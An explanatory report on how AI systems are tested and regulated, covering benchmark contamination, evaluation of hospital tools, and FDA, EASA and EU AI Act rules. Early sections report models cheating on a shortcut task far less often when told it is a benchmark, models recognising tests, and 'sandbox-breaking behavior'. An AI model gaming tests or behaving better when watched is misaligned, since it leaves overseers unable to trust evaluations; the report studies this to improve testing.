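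Some models passed such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that wasn't in the problem description, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three reproduced some of the solutions or problem descriptions in detail, and Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, though it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

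OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others let incomplete solutions pass. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten percentage points of that 80.3% must have come from broken ones.

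Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of the problems. A large gap between the two scores would be a useful warning, although it might also arise because the cleaner problems are easier or harder than the rest.

A classifier's training and test data can also overlap, for example when both include scans from one patient. But its developers have the training set and can check for this. Companies rarely disclose everything an LLM was trained on, so a buyer usually can't check. A hospital's own unpublished charts from last month are a much safer test than published case reports, which may be in the model's training data.

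### Models that recognise a test

Testing a model on new questions can still mislead if the model behaves differently in tests. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reported that the model said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did in the company's tests, and that Anthropic said this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

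Anthropic also used tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour tests, the readings linked the model's recognition of a test to a choice it made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and objects that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. Without that information, a buyer can't tell whether the tests made the model look safer than it is.

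A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. It tested Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that made it easy to cheat by taking a shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

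The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The task was also an obvious trap, so neither 34% nor 7% is a good estimate of how often Fable cheats in ordinary work. But if a model recognised every test and responded this strongly, its measured rate of cheating would be about a fifth of its true rate.

Adding more test cases would not correct this error, because they would all be unrepresentative in the same way. Evaluators can replay requests from real users, compare the model's results with and without signs that it is being tested, and check a random sample of its everyday work. The problem is probably most serious in tests for cheating and rule-breaking. It is less obvious why recognising a test would change how accurately a model summarises a chart, but the hospital can check by comparing its test results with the sample of everyday work. The sepsis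 score doesn't have this problem, because it receives the same measurements in a test as on the ward.

### The case for general benchmarks

These difficulties might make a hospital want to ignore public benchmarks altogether. Some researchers doubted them long before the trouble with SWE-bench. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares benchmarks of general ability to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything in the world. The paper argues that such benchmarks lack construct validity, meaning that they don't measure what people claim they measure. One example is GLUE, a test of "general language understanding". Its creators asked colleagues for suggestions and narrowed them down partly by practical criteria such as licensing, rather than working from a theory of what understanding language involves. Raji and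 colleagues think benchmarks should test concrete tasks in a known context.

*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) calls for a new profession, "model metrology", to build tests that cover one well-defined use, generate new cases each time and are easy for customers to run with their own rules. Its example is Air Canada, which had to pay a customer after its chatbot promised a discount for bereaved travellers that the airline's policy didn't allow. No general benchmark would have predicted that error, but the airline could have had another LLM play difficult customers, such as an angry stranded traveller or someone pressing for a discount, and checked the chatbot's promises against its written policy.

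Both groups accept that general benchmarks have uses. A hospital can't run 3,000 charts through forty models, but it can use public scores to choose three worth testing. People also ask chatbots for help with things that test designers didn't anticipate, and a set of narrow tests can't cover those requests.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) give a mathematical argument for testing models on many tasks. They define a model's generality as its average performance over all the tasks it might meet. They argue that testing on n tasks instead of one reduces the uncertainty about that average by a factor of about √n, so with 25 tasks the uncertainty is about a fifth as large. They don't defend every popular benchmark, and they find that scores on abstract puzzles meant to measure intelligence are a poor guide to which models people prefer.

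The argument depends on new tasks resembling the tested ones, and even then it applies only to average accuracy across tasks. Suppose a model's accuracy varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Testing the model on 25 tasks gives its average accuracy with a standard error of 3 points. But its accuracy on a new task could easily be 15 points above or below that average, and testing more tasks would hardly narrow the range. A general benchmark can therefore help a hospital decide which model to try first, but the hospital still needs its own test before relying on the model to summarise charts.

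### Questions to ask about any system

A system needs more evidence behind it when its errors could do more harm or when people are less likely to catch them in time. The questions to ask are much the same for a classifier and a chatbot, although some are quick to answer for a classifier.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What is the task, and what counts as a failure? | A written definition, including who decided the correct answers and how often experts agreed |
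| Could the system have seen the test answers? | Unpublished or newly written cases, and a check for overlap with the training data where possible |
| Does it work here? | A silent test of the whole product on consecutive local cases, with any threshold fixed beforehand |
| Does it work worse for some people? | Results for groups named in advance, with the number of cases in each |
| How common could serious errors be? | The number of independent cases, the errors graded by severity, and an upper bound for each use |
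| Do the results change when nothing important has changed? | Repeated runs and reworded requests, or proof that the output is deterministic |
| Does it help the people who use it? | A trial with real users, compared with what they do now |
| Does it behave differently when tested? | Results with and without signs of a test, and checks on a random sample of everyday work |
| Is it still the system that was tested? | A fixed version or a record of every change, a new test after each one, and monitoring for drift |

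## How regulators and standards bodies treat the two kinds

Most AI rules don't distinguish language models from task-specific systems. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, first considers what a product is for, while aviation bodies first consider how a model learned. The European Union has one set of duties for risky uses and another for general-purpose models. These choices affect who has to show that a system works, though for some products no one is required to.

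### Medical devices and their intended use

In the United States, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) explains that the agency judges this intention from the maker's statements, the product's design and how it reaches customers. Much administrative software is not a device, so a chatbot that only drafts insurance letters would probably need no clearance, while a product that used the same model to recommend treatments for individual patients would.

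The FDA has three main routes to market for medical devices. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. A device of low or moderate risk can go through the 510(k) process if its maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. If no predicate exists, the maker submits a "De Novo" request instead.

This approach suits task-specific systems. A tumour detector can misread a mammogram, but it can't recommend drugs. A language model can go outside its stated purpose, and the FDA gives two examples. A product meant to summarise a consultation might add a diagnosis nobody had mentioned, and an app for checking whether a herb and a drug interact might suggest a different combination. Either product would then be performing the function of a regulated device, although it had seemed to need little or no oversight.

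Which software counts as a medical device can also change when the FDA revises its guidance. Carey writes in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that a January 2026 document could allow wider use of LLMs in radiology. Software that analyses the images is still a device, but some tools that summarise radiologists' reports may not be.

### Planned changes to a model

A device maker can ask the FDA to approve some changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make these changes without a new submission for each one. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the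 changes must stay within the device's intended use. Changes outside the plan may need a new submission.

Suppose the maker of a tumour detector wants to retrain it every year. The maker's plan could name the source of the new scans, the test set, and the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity. If the retrained version fell below either minimum, the maker would have to keep selling the old one.

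A similar plan is harder to write for a product that runs on another company's language model, because the product's maker may not know what the next version will change or when it will arrive. The FDA has long held that a device maker using bought-in software gives up control over the software's development but "still bears the responsibility" for the device's safety. A maker could reduce the problem by requiring a fixed version of the model in its contract.

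### Whether the FDA has authorised a language model

Public sources conflict on whether the FDA has authorised any medical device that uses an LLM. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found none that involved an LLM. In June 2026, UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it described as the first medical software with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). In September, however, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that was "generative AI-enabled".

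UpDoc's product helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The patient's doctor chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model handles the conversation, while a locked, deterministic algorithm calculates the dose. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists the product as a drug dose calculator, cleared on 23 December 2025.

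Both statements could be true. In 2024 the FDA defined a generative AI-enabled device as one in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". If the agency regards the dose as the output that matters and the conversation as a way of entering data, UpDoc contains an LLM but isn't a generative AI-enabled device. That is only a guess at the agency's reasoning, and the distinction is questionable because the dose depends on what the language model records. If the model recorded a blood glucose reading of 180 as 80, the algorithm would calculate a dose from the wrong number.

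There is little published evidence on how often that might happen. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* doesn't mention a language model, and marks clinical studies and non-clinical performance as "not applicable". It compares UpDoc with an older insulin product, the d-Nav System, and relies on software documentation and on usability studies with patients and clinicians. The FDA warns on its list of AI devices that such summaries leave out most of what companies submit, so the company may well have tested UpDoc's conversations, but a hospital can't learn their error rate from the summary.

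UpDoc's clearance includes a change plan that lets the company add newly approved insulins, more languages and new ways of entering data, among other things. Each update has to pass all its automated tests and leave the dosing logic deterministic. The listed changes don't include replacing the language model, so it's unclear from the summary whether UpDoc could do that without going back to the FDA.

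### Proposals for generative AI devices

The FDA has begun to work out a policy for devices in which generative AI plays a central part. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper. The web page introducing it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposed grid for judging risk. One axis runs from software that only informs to software that acts by itself, and the other measures the harm that would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. A tool that explains what a blood test measures would rank low on both, and one that changed insulin doses unsupervised would rank high on both. Covington notes that the discussion paper doesn't specify how much evidence each part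 of the grid would require.

The paper also suggests assessing these devices somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) first reported the idea. Because nobody can test every input such a device might receive, the FDA is considering exam-style benchmarks, supervised trial use, a defined scope of practice and repeated evaluation.

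The comparison with doctors is weakest for the exams. An exam can test a small part of medicine because a person who answers hard questions correctly can usually answer easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, described earlier, suggest that people make mistakes when they assume the same of AI. Supervised use on real patients is much better evidence, and the FDA proposes combining benchmarks with what it calls clinical confirmation.

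According to the paper, a company that builds a device on another company's model has to evaluate the finished device. Model developers could choose to give the FDA confidential information about their models, which device makers could then cite with permission. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to a supplier of gel capsules telling the agency, but not the drug company, how it makes them. Filing the information would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

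The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitored it closely afterwards. This could work for frequent, mild errors. Rare, serious errors might take many months of data to detect, and monitoring would detect them only through harm to patients.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them. That argument is strong for the model itself, but a developer can't know that a particular hospital's search step misses the allergy page. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York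 University, divides the work more sensibly. She told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, and that hospitals should vet them and use them responsibly.

Formal guidance could take years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance came much later. Meanwhile, the TEMPO pilot lets some companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. One of them, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent. The FDA still does not oversee general-purpose chatbots that people consult about their health.

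### Reporting guidelines for medical studies

Medical researchers distinguish language models from other AI models more clearly than the FDA does. They use checklists of what a published study should report, and there is now a separate one for language models. STARD-AI (2025) has 40 items and covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, such as a test of a tumour detector. TRIPOD+AI (2024) has 27 items and covers models that predict a patient's condition or future, such as a sepsis score. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) has 19 main items and covers language models in healthcare, with some items that apply only to certain tasks or study designs.

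| What researchers should report | STARD-AI | TRIPOD+AI | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | The AI test and how its developers built it | The full model, or a way for others to get predictions from it | The model's name, version and last date of training |
| Choices that affect the output | The threshold for a positive result | The predictors and how the researchers handled them | The prompts and settings such as temperature |
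| The correct answer | The reference test, such as a biopsy | The outcome and how the researchers assessed it | How people labelled or graded the text, and how far they agreed |
| Performance | Test results set against the reference test | Discrimination and calibration, including for key subgroups | Measures suited to the task |

The differences follow from the outputs. A reader can recalculate sensitivity from a table of test results, but can't interpret a summary's score without knowing who graded the summary and by what rules. A study also needs to include the prompt to fully describe the system it tested.

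The two kinds sometimes overlap. Researchers who use an LLM to predict deaths have good reason to follow both TRIPOD checklists, because the model version and prompt affect the result and the probabilities still need calibrating. All three guidelines govern reporting rather than quality, so a study can follow every item and still show that the system is useless.

### Learning methods in aviation

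Aviation bodies divide AI by how it learns. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning that assists or works alongside pilots and other staff. The paper covers supervised learning (from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data). EASA left reinforcement learning (by trial and reward) for later, and the paper doesn't cover systems that keep learning in service. In November 2025 EASA began turning this work into formal rules with its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07.

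SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe have been jointly writing the industry standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, which is narrower still. They limited the first edition to supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service.

These limits reflect how aviation regulators approve equipment. Engineers have to state what a component must do, define the conditions in which it will operate and show by tests that it meets each requirement. A frozen model with labelled examples fits that process reasonably well. A model that kept learning in flight would no longer be the one the engineers had tested. With reinforcement learning, there is no set of correct actions to test against, and the results depend heavily on how realistic the simulator was.

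A chatbot also fits badly, because its training mixes several methods and nobody can list the conditions in which people will use it. But the learning method is only a rough guide to reliability. The first Epic sepsis model learned from labelled examples and still performed poorly.

### Two sets of duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI, comes closest to separating the two kinds. One set of duties applies to high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by use. These include AI that screens job applicants, scores people for credit or serves as a safety component in certain products. Providers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy.

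The other set applies to general-purpose models, which the Act defines by their "significant generality" and ability to perform many distinct tasks. Their providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs to this group.

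The two sets of duties overlap. If a company builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model, the model's provider has one set of duties and the tool's provider has the other. Wang and colleagues point out that a company can legally become a provider if it substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose.

The duties also start at different times. Those for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. Providers must therefore already document a general-purpose model, but the Act's accuracy requirement won't apply to a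 hiring tool built on it until December 2027. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, still apply.

### Machine evidence in American courts

In the United States, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 does not distinguish between the two kinds. If a party offers machine output in court without an expert witness, the output would have to meet the standard that already applies to experts, which requires enough facts or data, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. The draft exempts "simple scientific instruments".

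The rule is not in force. The public could comment on it until February 2026, and under the usual timetable it couldn't take effect before December 2027.

The same standard would raise different questions for the two kinds of system. A party that offered a face match might have to show how often the software makes false matches on images of similar quality at the threshold used. For a chatbot's analysis of a contract, the judge would need to know the version, the prompt and how well the model does on similar contracts. The rule would not have helped Angela Lipps, because it governs what evidence a court may hear, not what police need for an arrest.

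### Regulating uses or regulating models

Wang and colleagues think that lawmakers should mostly regulate what AI does and its effects, whatever the technology. Most task-specific systems that worry lawmakers help people make decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to. These uses raise similar concerns about discrimination, privacy and the right to an explanation, so one law can sensibly cover many of them. But a single language model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and produce computer code. A rule that covers all three has to ignore most of what makes each one risky, which leaves only technical properties to regulate, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. These are easy to measure but often have little to do with harm.

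Some legislation written for one kind of AI is applied to the other. New Mexico's House Bill 60, for example, defined AI broadly enough to include systems that generate content, but required disclosure of the datasets' owners and the "factors in the data" behind an output. A lender can report that income and missed payments lowered someone's score, but the developer of a chatbot trained on much of the web has no comparable list of factors for a sentence it generates.

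New York's bill A6453-B has the opposite mismatch. Its definition of AI would fit a credit score, but its provisions on the theft of model weights (the learned parameters) are clearly meant for generative systems. The bill became the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. But the act's main duties apply only to large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, so the definition would have little effect on a company that sells credit scores.

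Rules based on technology can also encourage companies to avoid the regulated category without reducing the risk. EU law on genetically modified crops singled out one technique, recombinant DNA, and seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be just as risky. Computing thresholds have a similar weakness, since one might cover a harmless climate model and miss a program that spreads misinformation using little computing power.

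Wang and colleagues would still allow technical criteria if regulating the use is impractical, if the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and if the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs. They suggest that a requirement for image generators to block sexual images of real people might qualify, because such images do harm as soon as they exist and are hard to remove.

### The case for duties on general-purpose models

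The best argument for regulating the models themselves is that some harms are too serious to wait for. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, punishing the user afterwards would not undo the harm. Wang and colleagues accept this, and compare it to nuclear safety, where regulators control the materials and the plants instead of waiting for accidents. But they criticise California's SB 1047, a vetoed bill that would have made developers assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, because they think a test of the model alone can't account for how people will use it. That is true, but a model that gives a tester working instructions for a weapon is dangerous whatever its intended use. The test's limits therefore seem a reason to treat a reassuring result with caution rather than to skip the test.

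Products built on the same model can share its faults. Suppose an update makes the model behind 500 hospitals' assistants worse at reading drug doses. If the developer had to announce updates and known faults, every hospital could run its own tests immediately. Otherwise, each would have to discover the problem for itself. The FDA's proposed files on models would be voluntary, so they would not help if a developer chose not to disclose the problem.

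Liability law may not fill this gap. Courts usually hold companies responsible only for harm they could have foreseen, which is why telephone makers aren't liable for crimes that people plan by phone. The supplier of a component is generally liable if the component was defective. But once another company has fine-tuned a model and built it into a product, it can be very hard to tell which company caused which part of the product's behaviour. Wang and colleagues describe these difficulties in detail but don't think model developers should escape responsibility.

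The two sides therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. The case for model-level duties is strong when those duties don't depend on how the model is used, such as protecting the weights, documenting the training and giving notice of changes. The case for officially certifying a model as reliable is much weaker, because the evidence has to come from testing the finished product where people use it.

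### Whether "narrow" and "general" are outdated

Some writers would drop the distinction. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a policy report for the New Lines Institute in Washington, Carchidi (2026) writes that the old categories of "narrow" and "general" models "today appear quaint". He proposes judging systems by whether they are fit for safety-critical work, where a failure could hurt people or the environment. To be fit for it, a system should be accurate for its intended application and always give the same output for the same input.

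This standard is attractive because it applies equally to a self-driving car and a chatbot. It also fits the insulin case, where UpDoc's designers used fixed rules to set the dose. Carchidi wants the US government to spend $1.5 billion over five years on systems that combine machine learning with explicit rules and logic, which he thinks can offer stronger guarantees.

But his second requirement would rule out a chatbot whose summaries are all correct but worded differently. He also still relies on the distinction, since his main complaint is that "general-purpose" models can't meet the standard.

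The categories still help regulators decide whom to ask for what. The maker of a tumour detector usually knows what the detector is for, what data went into it and when it will change. For a product that runs on a language model, that knowledge may be split between a developer, a vendor and a hospital, so a rule that places every duty on one of them will require something that party can't provide.
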